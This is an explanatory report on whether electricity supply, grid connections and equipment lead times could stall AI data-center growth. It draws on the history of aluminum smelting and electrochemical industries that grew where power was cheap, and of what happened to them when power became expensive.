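# Electricity supply and grid lead times as a limit on AI data-center growth

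## How does an AI data center get its power, and what would count as a stall?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. The largest campuses use as much electricity as a small city. According to *AI data centers*, a tracker kept by the research organization Epoch AI, the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Getting a grid connection, a new power line or a large gas turbine often takes longer. This delay might stop the growth of AI computing, slow it, or only push it toward other places and other sources of power.

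### Power, energy and firm capacity

Power is the rate at which electricity flows, measured here in gigawatts (GW), and energy is the total that flows over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 8.76 TWh. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for around a million US homes.

Gigawatts and terawatt-hours can give quite different impressions of the same industry. Gartner (2026), a market-research firm, put the power demand of the world's data centers in 2025 at 104 GW and their electricity consumption at 447 TWh. That consumption averages 51 GW over the year, about half the power demand figure. The gap probably comes from idle servers, spare margin, and new halls that operators have not yet filled. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US electricity industry's research institute, similarly says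 that a single data center with a peak capacity of 100 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) probably won't use that much around the clock.

Peak demand is harder for the grid to meet than average demand. Operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they plan for the worst hour of the year. A customer that might draw 1 GW in that hour needs 1 GW of grid capacity, even if its average draw is far lower.

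A power plant's rated output also differs from its firm capacity, the part of that output planners can count on when demand peaks. A data center needs enough firm capacity to match its load. A solar farm rated at 1 GW can produce that much at noon under a clear sky, but it produces nothing after dark. If the grid's demand peaks on a winter evening, planners credit the farm with almost none of its rating. They credit a gas plant with most of its rating, less an allowance for breakdowns and interrupted fuel supply. Batteries can raise a solar farm's firm capacity, but *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that current systems run down after a few hours.

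### From the power plant to the chip

A transformer first raises a generator's output to a high voltage, often several hundred thousand volts, to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. Power equals voltage times current, and the loss grows with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy. Transmission lines then carry the electricity across country to a substation, a yard of transformers, switches and circuit breakers, which lowers the voltage. Electricity for a house goes through several more steps after that, but a gigawatt campus usually draws power directly from the transmission grid through its own substation. Inside the campus, switchgear divides the supply among the buildings, batteries cover brief interruptions, and equipment in or near the server racks converts the grid's alternating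 current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

Every link has to carry the full load. A region can have spare generating capacity and still be unable to serve a new campus because the line into that district is full or the substation's transformer hasn't arrived. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tightening supplies of gas turbines and transformers, along with delayed grid connections. On-site generation, or making the power at the data center, avoids long-distance transmission but still requires turbines and transformers.

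Graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, use only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other server components, the network, conversion losses and cooling. A site's power is commonly given as either IT power, which covers the computing hardware, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A site with 1,000 MW of IT power therefore needs 1,200 to 1,400 MW in total.

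### Two queues

Before a new power plant or customer can connect to the grid, a grid operator or utility must study how it would affect the rest of the system. The list of projects waiting for study and approval is called an interconnection queue. In practice there are two queues, one for plants and one for customers, and they are easy to confuse.

A data-center developer applies to connect to the grid as a large load, a single customer big enough to need its own grid study. Engineers check whether the lines, transformers and power plants can serve the site in the hour when the grid is most strained. Companies that want to build power plants wait in a separate generator queue, where engineers check whether nearby lines can carry each plant's output without overloading. Either study can end with a list of equipment that someone has to build before the project can connect, and the whole process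 often takes years.

A long generator queue therefore does not by itself show that data centers are waiting, though delays in connecting generators can also delay data centers. A utility may have room on its lines for a campus but too little firm capacity to supply it, so the campus depends on plants that are still waiting to connect. A developer who builds a gas plant next to the data center and wants to sell surplus power to the grid may need approval to connect both the data center and the plant.

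### How much power AI uses now

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. Epoch AI counted the chips that the five largest makers had sold, multiplied each by its maximum rated power, and multiplied the result by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The estimate therefore assumes that all the chips run at maximum power at the same time.

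Some of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) by then. About 16 million of that was in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The same proportions would put the power capacity in use at very roughly 18 to 24 GW.

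Using a different method, EPRI, working with Epoch AI, put US AI capacity at only 5 GW in August 2025. A few months of growth and the inclusion of other countries can't plausibly explain a sixfold difference, so much of it must come from differences in what the estimates count. The absolute level of AI power use is uncertain, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

The growth rate is a bit more certain. Ostrovsky describes data-center power requirements as roughly doubling every year. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, estimated in September 2026 that the world's data centers would need 161 GW that year, with AI servers accounting for 33.4 percent, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. That is about 54 GW for AI, nearly double Epoch AI's 30 GW, though the two firms count differently. Measures of energy show slower growth. Gartner puts the rise in AI servers' consumption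 at 84 percent in 2026, from 95 to 175 TWh, with conventional servers barely changing. For 2025 the IEA found a rise of 17 percent across all data centers and 50 percent at those dedicated to AI, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a summary of the IEA's work by the telecom company Gruppo TIM. Doubling every year is at the fast end of this range, but it is a convenient round number for the arithmetic below.

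The largest single sites have grown a little faster than that. The record for IT power at one site rose from 237 MW in August 2024, at a Google campus, to 946 MW in June 2026, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's fitted trend doubles every ten months. By November the largest site was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The site figures are estimates, largely from satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Concentration matters as much as the total, because a grid with room for ten 100 MW sites in ten different districts may have no single place for a 1,000 MW site.

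### More computing from the same power

Electricity limits AI only through what the chips do with it. Compute, the total calculating capacity of the chips available for training and running AI models, follows an identity:

compute = power × computing per watt

Growth in computing capacity is likewise growth in power multiplied by growth in energy efficiency. The usual figure for efficiency growth comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). EPRI gives a range from 26 percent a year, based on a broad set of 47 processors, to 40 percent, based on nine widely used AI chips. Epoch AI's separate records for computing capacity and power at a single site point to the top of that range. Record capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months, while record power has grown by a factor of 2.3. The ratio is 1.4, which implies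 efficiency growth of about 40 percent a year.

In 2025, OpenAI added power capacity and also got more compute from each watt by using better chips. Its data-center capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI estimates, from the chips likely to be in those buildings, that its compute grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a factor of more than four.

The power needed to train a single model also depends on how long training takes, so a developer short of power can run a smaller cluster for longer. EPRI therefore estimates power growth by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in duration and efficiency. The result, 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), is about 2.3 times a year. Developers can extend training only so far, because the largest runs already last more than 100 days and a longer run could let competitors get ahead.

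If power doubles each year and efficiency improves by 40 percent, compute grows 2.8-fold a year and doubles about every eight months. If power stopped growing, compute could still grow 1.4-fold a year and double about every 25 months, provided that operators keep replacing old chips with new ones without increasing total power use.

That proviso is hard to meet. After years of doubling, half of the installed power feeds chips less than a year old, so there is little old hardware to replace. On these assumptions, operators would have to replace about a third of the fleet in the first year to keep compute growing at 40 percent, including chips only about eighteen months old. AI hardware generally lasts several years, and retirements have so far hardly affected the total, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes. Operators might still scrap chips early if power were scarce enough, since each replacement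 would free power they couldn't get any other way. More likely, compute would grow by less than 40 percent at first, then faster as the fleet aged.

### Delay, relocation and stall

A power shortage can delay growth in AI compute, so that the same growth arrives later, or relocate it, so that the same total growth happens in other places. It can also cause a stall, which is a lasting fall in the growth rate of total compute worldwide. A lasting slowdown to 1.4 times a year, after years of growth at 2.8 times, would be a stall even though compute would still be rising.

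Suppose capacity doubles every T months and every project comes into service d months late. Capacity at any date is then what it would otherwise have been d months earlier, or 2^(−d/T) times the undelayed level. With a twelve-month doubling time, a six-month delay leaves capacity at 2^(−0.5), or 71 percent, of that level. The 29 percent shortfall is permanent, but once the delay is constant, capacity doubles every twelve months as before. The same delay causes a smaller percentage shortfall when growth is slower. At 50 percent a year, the IEA's rate for AI-dedicated sites, doubling takes about 20 months and a six-month delay leaves capacity at 82 percent of the undelayed level.

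A fixed cap on yearly additions makes growth linear instead. Suppose turbine factories, transformer makers and line crews could together support only 30 GW of new AI capacity a year. Capacity after n years would then be 30 + 30n GW. The table starts from 30 GW and gives capacity in gigawatts. The uncapped columns illustrate the formula and are not forecasts.

| End of year | No limit | Six-month delay | Additions capped at 30 GW a year |
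|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2026 | 60 | 42 | 60 |
| 2027 | 120 | 85 | 90 |
| 2028 | 240 | 170 | 120 |
| 2029 | 480 | 339 | 150 |

The table's early rows are misleading because the delay lowers the total sooner than the cap does. By the end of 2026 the delay has reduced the total by 18 GW, while the cap hasn't reduced it at all. The capped total is still slightly higher a year later, and the delayed total overtakes it only in 2028. By 2029 the capped total is growing by just 25 percent a year. One bad year therefore isn't enough to tell a delay from a stall, and a cap may still exist even if growth was good that year. The cap in the table is not absurdly low, since TrendForce's *2026 AI Server Outlook* forecasts that the five largest North American cloud companies will add a combined 15 GW of data-center capacity in 2026.

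Real caps tend to rise, because manufacturers expand when their order backlogs grow. If the suppliers in the example raised their output by 20 percent a year, the growth rate of total capacity would fall toward 20 percent instead of toward zero, which would still be a stall compared with doubling, but a milder one.

Relocation changes where the gigawatts are but leaves the worldwide total in the "no limit" column. For that to happen, the receiving regions have to grow very fast. If half of the 30 GW were in one region and that region accepted no more, everywhere else would have to grow from 15 to 45 GW in the first year and to 105 GW in the second to keep the worldwide total doubling each year. The places with spare power may also start from a small base. *Powering Data* (Kim et al., 2026), a Columbia Business School presentation, attributes about 85 percent of the world's data-center electricity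 use in 2024 to the United States, China and Europe. If a move takes an extra year to organize, it counts as both a relocation and a delay.

Delay can also become a stall if the wait keeps getting longer. Suppose projects come into service three months late after one year, six months late after two, and so on. Each calendar year then brings only nine months' worth of growth, and the doubling time rises from twelve months to sixteen while the delay keeps growing.

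## Why did aluminum and electrochemical plants grow where power was cheap?

Companies have built aluminum smelters near cheap electricity since the 1890s, and smelting still uses more power than data centers. China's smelters alone used about 520 TWh in 2021 to make 38.5 million tonnes of metal, according to *Ionic liquids as electrolytes in aluminum electrolysis*. Gartner puts the electricity use of all the world's data centers in 2025 at 447 TWh.

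### How a smelter turns electricity into metal

Aluminum is made from alumina, a white powder of aluminum and oxygen that refineries extract from an ore called bauxite. The two elements bond so strongly that separating them directly would take more than 2,000 °C, as *Soft Sensors in the Primary Aluminum Production Process Based on Neural Networks* explains. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found how to separate them with an electric current at about 960 °C. Smelters still use their method, called the Hall-Héroult process.

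It takes place in a pot, a steel box with a carbon lining. The pot contains molten cryolite, a fluoride salt that dissolves alumina. Carbon blocks, the anodes, hang in the liquid, and direct current flows from them through the melt to the lining. Aluminum ions gain electrons at the bottom and become liquid metal, which is heavier than the melt and stays there until workers siphon it off. The oxygen combines with the carbon of the anodes and escapes as carbon dioxide, so the anodes slowly burn away. The overall reaction is:

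2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

Producing each aluminum atom takes three electrons, so a kilogram of metal takes about 2,980 ampere-hours of charge, regardless of the pot's design. Energy is charge times voltage, so at about 4.5 volts a kilogram requires 13.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the present world average for the pot itself according to *1.5 °C pathways for the Global Industry Classification (GICS) sectors chemicals, aluminium*. Real pots run at a slightly lower voltage but waste a few percent of the current. Engineers can therefore save energy only by lowering the voltage or wasting less current.

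About half of the electricity a smelter uses ends up as heat, some of which keeps the cryolite molten. If the current stops for more than a few hours, the melt starts to solidify, and restarting a frozen pot is slow and expensive. A smelter therefore needs nearly constant power day and night, all year.

Smelters have slowly become more efficient. Nappi's *Public Policy and Competitiveness* (1990) put consumption at about 7 kWh per pound, half the 1930 figure. That is 15,400 kWh per tonne, although the paper elsewhere uses 13,500, perhaps for a newer plant. International Aluminium Institute slides in TMS's *The Aluminium Story* (2019) show a fall of more than 15 percent since 1980. Today's average is 14,200 kWh per tonne, including the power used to convert alternating to direct current and to run pollution controls. At that rate, 1 GW supplied all year is enough to make about 620,000 tonnes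 of aluminum.

Halving electricity consumption per unit of output over sixty years means that efficiency improved by little more than 1 percent a year, compared with roughly 40 percent a year for AI chips. A smelting company that wanted to double its output therefore had to find almost twice the power.

### Electricity's share of the cost

Nappi found that energy made up about 40 percent of a smelter's direct operating costs, excluding alumina. Weber and Elmquist (2016), in *Century-Old Bond for Aluminum Smelters and Utilities Falls Apart*, put the share at up to a third of costs for US producers.

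A large share doesn't by itself explain where smelters go. If electricity cost the same everywhere, it could be 90 percent of the bill and a company would still have no reason to move. The difference in cost between sites is what matters, and Nappi measured it by splitting up the variance of total cost:

variance of total cost = sum, over all inputs, of the covariance between that input's cost and total cost

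Energy accounted for about 70 percent of the variance in smelting costs between countries. An input's share of the variance is large if it is expensive in the same places where smelting as a whole is expensive. Nappi had no plant-by-plant data, so his figures are approximations drawn from published work and industry interviews. But labor and the other inputs would have to matter far more than he thought to change the result.

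Power prices differed widely. Nappi cites an OECD study that put the cost of generation in 1981 at 2.4 cents per kWh for hydropower, 3.9 for nuclear, 4.8 for coal and 6.6 for oil. At those rates, the 15,400 kWh needed to make a tonne of aluminum cost about $370 from a dam and $1,020 from an oil-fired plant.

A smelter needs almost two tonnes of alumina for each tonne of aluminum. Ships and trains can easily carry both, but in 1890 electricity could hardly be transmitted any distance. Financial History (2024) repeats an old description of aluminum as "congealed electricity", which fairly describes the economics, because a company that smelted next to a waterfall could ship the waterfall's energy, as metal, to customers hundreds of miles away.

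### Niagara Falls

The developers of Niagara raised money for a very large power plant before they knew who would buy the power. The Niagara Falls Power Company got its charter in 1886 but had no capital until 1889, when a new construction company contracted to develop the first 100,000 horsepower (75 MW), according to Foster's *Electrical Transmission at Niagara Falls*. Work on the tunnel to carry off the water began in 1892. The plant started supplying factories in the town on August 26, 1895, and had all ten of its 5,000-horsepower generators by May 1900, according to *Invention & Technology*.

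Many people doubted that anyone could sell so much electricity. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers' *The Niagara Falls Electrical Handbook* (1904) recalls that the plan staggered managers of existing power stations, who were used to adding 150 kilowatts at a time, and concedes that their doubts were mostly reasonable on the evidence of the day. Another developer's water-power canal nearby was a bad precedent. It was finished in 1861, but its water ran over the cliff unused for about a decade, until Charles Gaskill built a flour mill at the end of the canal.

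Electrochemical companies solved the problem. The table shows the largest electrochemical customers of the Niagara Falls Power Company in 1904 and is based on the handbook's list.

| Company | Main product | Maximum power (horsepower) | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | Calcium carbide, for acetylene lamps | 15,000 | 11.2 |
| Pittsburgh Reduction (later Alcoa) | Aluminum | 8,000 | 6.0 |
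| Castner Electrolytic Alkali | Caustic soda and chlorine | 7,000 | 5.2 |
| Carborundum | Silicon carbide, for grinding | 5,000 | 3.7 |

Electrochemical plants, including several smaller firms, took about 40,500 horsepower, more than half of the power company's peak of 75,000. Pittsburgh Reduction also bought power from the company that by then owned the old canal. The generators assigned to Pittsburgh Reduction there totaled about 13 MW, roughly half the capacity of that company's main power house.

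Two of the four businesses in the table didn't exist when investors put up the money in 1889. The Carborundum Company was founded in 1891, and calcium carbide became a commercial product only after workers at a North Carolina aluminum plant made it by accident in 1892. Carborundum began in Monongahela, Pennsylvania, with furnaces that used 120 horsepower from steam-driven generators. It moved to Niagara in 1895 with 1,000 horsepower and had 5,000 by 1904. Cheap power attracted an existing company and then let it grow to use about forty times as much power as it had in Monongahela.

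Electricity could also split salt. The Acker Process Company used about 3,800 horsepower from the canal company and passed 9,000 amperes through molten salt lying on molten lead. Chlorine gas came off at the top and was used to make bleaching powder. The sodium dissolved in the lead, and a jet of steam turned the sodium into caustic soda. The furnaces ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

Aluminum and electrochemical producers were very good customers for a hydroelectric plant. Nearly all of the plant's cost is in the tunnel, turbines and generators, which the owners have to pay for whether or not anyone uses the power. From each kilowatt of capacity, they can sell 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year to run a furnace around the clock, but less than half that to run streetlights.

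Most of the electrochemical plants stood within a mile of the Niagara generators. Buffalo, more than 20 miles away, did not get Niagara power until November 1896, according to Edison Tech Center's *Niagara Power Houses*. By 1904 the lines to the city could carry about 30,000 horsepower, so distance was already becoming less of an obstacle. Union Carbide still put its second works beside another source of water power, at Sault Ste. Marie, Michigan, with its own generating plant and a contract for 20,000 horsepower.

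### Norway and nitrogen

In Norway, the engineer Sam Eyde bought the Rjukan falls in 1902. *Energy history*, from Hydro, the company he later founded, describes how he then looked for a product to make with the power. He considered aluminum, but the ore was too far away. Nitrogen was available from the air, and in 1903 Eyde and the physicist Kristian Birkeland worked out how to turn it into fertilizer with an electric arc.

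The first factory, at Notodden, ran on an existing power station. Hydro then built its own stations. Construction at Svelgfoss began in 1905, and the station was the largest in Europe when it first delivered power in 1907. Vemork, near Rjukan, followed in 1911 with 108 MW, then the largest hydroelectric station in the world. Hydro built both mainly to supply its own fertilizer works.

The arc process needed extraordinary amounts of electricity. Air passed through an arc hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, but the gas falls apart again if it cools slowly, so the furnace had to chill it almost at once. Even then only 1 to 2 percent of what came out was nitric oxide. The plant let this react with more oxygen and dissolved the result in water to make nitric acid. Rouwenhorst, Jardali and colleagues (2021), in *From the Birkeland–Eyde process towards energy-efficient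 plasma-based NOX synthesis*, put the energy at 2.4 to 3.1 megajoules per mole of nitrogen. That converts to 48 to 61 megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne, three or four times what a tonne of aluminum takes today. By 1928 the process was using 238.6 MW and fixing 38,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, or 55 MWh per tonne, which fits the range. (Rouwenhorst and colleagues place this plant at Niagara Falls, apparently by mistake for Norway.)

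Meanwhile, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch in Germany had developed a different method, which went into production in 1913. It combines nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high pressure to make ammonia. This reaction gives off heat instead of absorbing it, and most of the energy goes into producing the hydrogen. Modern plants use 0.5 to 0.6 megajoules per mole, about a fifth of what the arc process used. Early plants were less efficient, so the gap in the 1920s was smaller. But a Haber-Bosch plant could get its hydrogen from coal, and later from natural gas, so it didn't need a waterfall for power. The arc process also had higher maintenance costs, and its gas was so dilute that it required enormous absorption towers. Rouwenhorst and colleagues cite a 1922 report in which the towers made up over 40 percent of the capital cost.

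Hydro first tried to improve the arc process, but in 1927 it bought a license for the ammonia process instead. By early 1928 it was rebuilding its plants at Rjukan and Notodden. According to Hydro's *1914*, the change quadrupled capacity. The company kept its dams and used their electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

If the power supply had stayed the same, fourfold output would mean using about 14 MWh per tonne. Present-day plants that get their hydrogen this way use 10 to 12, and 1920s equipment was less efficient, so Hydro may have needed some extra power. Most of the gain probably came from the new process, which let an industry short of electricity keep growing without finding four times as much of it. Nobody could repeat a gain of that size, because the theoretical minimum for making ammonia from water and air is 0.35 megajoules per mole, and today's best plants already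 use less than twice that.

The Haber-Bosch ammonia process, which now supplies almost all industrial nitrogen, also let countries with coal or gas build plants without hydropower. Even in Norway, the factory no longer had to stand beside the falls. By the late 1920s transmission lines could carry hundreds of megawatts, and Hydro built its next fertilizer plant at Herøya, on the coast, closer to its market.

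### The Pacific Northwest

Bonneville Dam, on the Columbia River between Oregon and Washington, began producing power in 1938. Its administrator, J. D. Ross, didn't want aluminum smelters because he thought they used too much electricity for the few people they employed, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. He wanted them to stay away at least until Grand Coulee, a much larger dam upstream, was finished in 1941.

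In 1938 and early 1939, members of Congress sharply questioned the project's low revenues. Ross died in March 1939, and that December his successor, Paul Raver, signed a contract with Alcoa for a smelter at Vancouver, Washington. The first transmission line from the dam reached the town at about the same time. The smelter's initial supply was 32.5 MW on average. At the 1930 rate of about 14 kWh per pound, that would have made a little over 9,000 tonnes of aluminum a year.

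World War II then created demand for the region's power faster than the power agency's salesmen could have. Reynolds Metals opened a smelter at Longview in 1941, and the federal Defense Plant Corporation built others around the region, largely to supply aircraft makers such as Boeing. By one estimate, Grand Coulee's electricity produced the aluminum in about a third of the planes built during the war. Demand collapsed in 1945, but the government sold its plants cheaply to Reynolds and Kaiser, and by 1946 the Northwest was making 36 percent of US aluminum ingot.

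The region eventually had ten smelters, with about 40 percent of US capacity and 6 to 7 percent of the world's. At full operation they drew an average of 3,150 MW (27.6 TWh a year), nearly a hundred times the power in Alcoa's first contract. They employed about 11,000 people, or three or four per megawatt, so Ross had been right that they would provide few jobs for the power they used. The Council notes, however, that the jobs paid well and that the smelters gave Bonneville a large, steady income and let it run the dams more evenly.

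### Would the power plants have existed without the smelters?

Lloyd O'Carroll, an analyst at the consultancy CRU Group, told Weber and Elmquist that the U.S. power plants would never have gone up without the smelters. His claim is too strong for the best-known U.S. cases.

Bonneville plainly doesn't fit O'Carroll's account. The dam was running more than a year before Alcoa signed, and the man in charge had been trying to keep smelters out. Niagara's first power house doesn't fit either, since its backers committed themselves before they had customers. The second, completed in early 1904, is better evidence for O'Carroll. By then electrochemical plants accounted for more than half of peak demand, and it's hard to see why the company would have doubled its capacity without them. Vemork, a 108 MW station in the Norwegian mountains, is the clearest example, although its customer made fertilizer,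 not metal. In 1911 the station had no other buyer of that size within reach.

So the claim holds best for remote sites before long transmission lines existed. Near cities, a big industrial customer mattered more for how soon a power plant paid for itself and how quickly its owners expanded it.

### The smelters that went to the wrong countries

Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reported that in 1968 companies were building new aluminum smelters in the industrial countries that analysts had expected to import the metal. It had seemed obvious that new smelters would go to poorer countries, because the industrial countries had already dammed many of their best rivers by the 1960s. Poorer countries still had large undeveloped rivers and, in some cases, bauxite.

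Britain had almost no smelting and little cheap hydropower. When its government looked into domestic production, it received many proposals, and three plants with a combined capacity of 260,000 tons were soon under way. Together they would need roughly half a gigawatt. One would run on coal and the other two on state-owned nuclear stations. Each of those two would use about a fifth of a large reactor's output, making it easier to fit such a large generator into the grid. West Germany planned 170,000 tons, initially powered by brown coal, with a projected expansion to 500,000. Japan expected to add over 500,000 tons of capacity, more than doubling its total, and would power it with coal, gas and fuel oil.

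The old pattern continued in some places. Norway was still building dams with smelters attached, and a Japanese, Australian and American consortium had decided to build a smelter of more than 200,000 tons powered by New Zealand's Manapouri hydroelectric project. Bahrain was planning one fueled by its own natural gas. But the magazine described the projects in poorer countries as moderate in size and far smaller in total than the expansion in rich ones.

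Cheap power helped attract plants where politics were stable and the investment climate was good, according to the article. Many of the best rivers for hydropower were in places that didn't meet those conditions. The rich countries also had the fastest-growing markets, and Japan had a policy of making basic materials at home even though its electricity was expensive. A company could accept a modestly higher power price in return for these advantages. Much of the new capacity depended on fossil fuels staying cheap, and nearly all of Japan's closed within twenty years.

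## What happened to aluminum when its power became expensive?

War in the Middle East in 1973 and the Iranian revolution in 1979 raised the price of oil and so the cost of running Japan's smelters, and nearly all of them closed. Most smelters in the United States later closed too, for reasons that had less to do with oil. World output of primary aluminum (metal made from ore, not scrap) still grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1973 to 73.8 million in 2025. Growth seems to have shifted to places with cheaper power, but world output hardly grew for much of the 1980s.

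### Japan

In the mid-1970s Japan was the second-largest aluminum smelting country outside the communist bloc, according to *Aluminum Industry* (1990), a chapter from a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Japan's output peaked at 1.2 million tonnes in 1977, according to Nappi, and had fallen 97 percent to 35,000 tonnes by 1988. Smelting typically took 15,400 kWh per tonne at the time, so the lost production had used about 2 GW of continuous power.

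Aluminum prices explain why so few plants survived. From 1980 to 1987 the US market price ranged from 47 to 76 cents a pound, or about $1,040 to $1,680 a tonne. At the lowest price, a smelter paying the full cost of oil-fired power, about $1,020 per tonne of aluminum, would have had almost nothing left to buy alumina.

Japan had closed more than half of its 1975 aluminum capacity by 1983, according to Resources' *Restructuring the Aluminum Industry*. The government and the industry planned the closures together, with aid for those who bore the losses. Dick Evans, a former head of the Canadian producer Alcan, said in Hotter's *Why history provides a cautionary tale for aluminium* (2022) that Japan made a strategic decision to shut its smelters and invest in Australia, Venezuela and Africa instead.

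Japanese companies invested in foreign smelters, so Japanese factories could go on using aluminum that those companies had helped to produce, but with other countries' electricity. A Japanese consortium took a share in the Boyne smelter in Queensland, alongside the producers Comalco and Kaiser. By the late 1980s more than half of Australia's primary aluminum exports went to Japan. In 1988 the trading company Mitsui and two Japanese manufacturers bought a quarter of two American smelters, at Ferndale in Washington and Frederick in Maryland. Marubeni and Kobe Steel joined the group planning Alouette, a 278,000-tonne smelter in Quebec.

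### A tenfold rate rise in the Pacific Northwest

In 1970 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams, estimated that the region's aluminum capacity could grow from 797,000 tons in 1965 to 3.8 million in 1985 (Hanners 2020, *Power plans*, part of a history of the smelter at Columbia Falls, Montana). That depended on the power rate staying near $2.10 per megawatt-hour and at least $1.50 below rates elsewhere. Bonneville thought this unlikely, and the region never reached half that capacity.

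The rate was still $2.50 per megawatt-hour in 1978, but by 1984 it was $25, which raised the electricity cost of a tonne of aluminum from about $39 to $385. The increase came mainly from new nuclear plants and had little to do with oil. Utilities had turned to nuclear power to meet growing demand because the region had already dammed most of the good sites on the Columbia. The plants ran far over budget, and some never opened. Existing customers had to help pay for them, including smelters that had come for the cheap hydropower.

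Even so, none of the ten Northwest smelters closed permanently in the 1980s, although four passed to new owners or operators. *Aluminum Industry* lists ten permanent closures in the United States during the decade, all of them in the South. Gulf Coast smelters ran on natural gas, which had been cheap, but their power now cost up to $40 per megawatt-hour. The Tennessee Valley Authority's rate rose from $20 to more than $37, and some of its customers effectively paid about $88 because their contracts charged them for power they didn't use. The Northwest's $25 rate was a shock to smelters there, but it was still lower than what many competitors paid.

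Bonneville also had good reason to keep the smelters it supplied open. Its revenue from them fell by a third in 1986, and that August it began tying their power rate to the price of aluminum. Under the terms in force from July 1989, a smelter paid $23 per megawatt-hour when aluminum sold for 74.8 to 77.4 cents a pound. The rate fell by $1 for each cent below that range, to a minimum of $16.20, and rose by about 75 cents for each cent above it, to a maximum of $28.80.

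Nappi thought such schemes helped individual regions but hurt the industry as a whole. They kept uneconomic smelters running when there was already too much aluminum, so prices had to fall further before any closed. The Northwest plants outlasted the slump, but they entered the next one dependent on a federal agency's goodwill for their power.

### When power was worth more than aluminum

California ran short of electricity in 2000, and prices rose along the whole West Coast. Bonneville was short too, because it had promised customers more than its dams could supply in a drought. Hotter reports that the Northwest's spot price, the price for immediate delivery, rose fifteenfold.

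According to Hanners's *CFAC shuts down* (2020), managers at the Columbia Falls smelter put their break-even price for power at about $30 per megawatt-hour, and they paid Bonneville about $25 under contract. Using a megawatt-hour to make aluminum therefore earned the company about $5. In early December the regional market price was $190 to $260, and by late January it reached $500 at peak hours. Even at $125, which Bonneville considered more realistic for 2001 as a whole, reselling the power would earn about $100 per megawatt-hour, twenty times as much as using it.

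The contract price doesn't affect whether smelting or reselling the power is more profitable. If a smelter pays c per unit of power, breaks even at a power price of b, and can resell at the market price p, it earns b − c per unit by smelting and p − c by reselling. Reselling is therefore better whenever p is higher than b, before the costs of shutting down. A cheap contract protects a smelter from high market prices only if the owner can't resell the power.

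Kaiser, Golden Northwest Aluminum and the owners of Columbia Falls held 1996 contracts that let them resell Bonneville's power if they cut production. On January 18, 2001, Columbia Falls agreed to shut down completely and put 171 MW back on the market. Its general manager, Steve Knight, told reporters that the power was "just so much more valuable than the metal." At least $60 million of the proceeds would go to Bonneville, and about $30 million would cover the year's wages and benefits for the plant's 585 workers. Knight expected to have roughly another $60 million to subsidize power after a restart.

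Hotter writes that prices rose after the smelters' long-term contracts had expired, but the contract at Columbia Falls still had eight months to run when the plant closed. Smelters had come to the region for cheap power, and when prices rose, the right to sell that power gave their owners a reason to close them.

Other smelters closed without a resale clause. Plunkert's *Aluminum*, the US Geological Survey's yearbook chapter for 2001, reports that Bonneville wanted to cut its commitments to aluminum companies by 1,100 MW and paid them an average of $20 for each megawatt-hour they gave up. Alcoa completed the sale of its Longview smelter on February 27, and the buyer announced the smelter's closure the next day. By the middle of the year, only 25,000 tonnes of the region's 1.64 million tonnes of annual capacity was still running.

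Many owners called the closures temporary, and Knight hoped to restart half of Columbia Falls in January 2002. Spot prices stayed extreme for months, but the smelters lost their claim on cheap power permanently. Bonneville had said publicly that it would stop selling smelters power at cost after 2006, and Columbia Falls had promised, in return for its deal, not to claim a right to federal power after that date. At the end of 2002, about 1.5 million tonnes of US smelting capacity was still shut, mostly in the Northwest, according to the U.S. Geological Survey.

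### From 33 US smelters to four in operation

The number of aluminum smelters in the United States depends on whether idle ones count. *Aluminum Industry* lists 33 in 1980, including one in Texas that had not run since 1978, and 23 in 1990. Plunkert also gives 23 for 2001, although most of the Northwest plants made little or no aluminum that year. Hotter found seven in 2022, two of them running at full capacity. Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*, counts six in 2025: two at full capacity, two at reduced capacity, and two idle (Hawesville, Kentucky, and New Madrid, Missouri).

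US smelters made 4.7 million tonnes of aluminum in 1980, 2.6 million in 2001 and 664,000 in 2025, a fall of 86 percent since 1980. No company has completed a new smelter in the country since the one in Mount Holly, South Carolina, opened in 1980. In the 1970s and 1980s companies put off new American plants and in some cases built in Canada, Australia or Brazil instead. Much of the industry's move happened because companies did not build new plants in the old locations.

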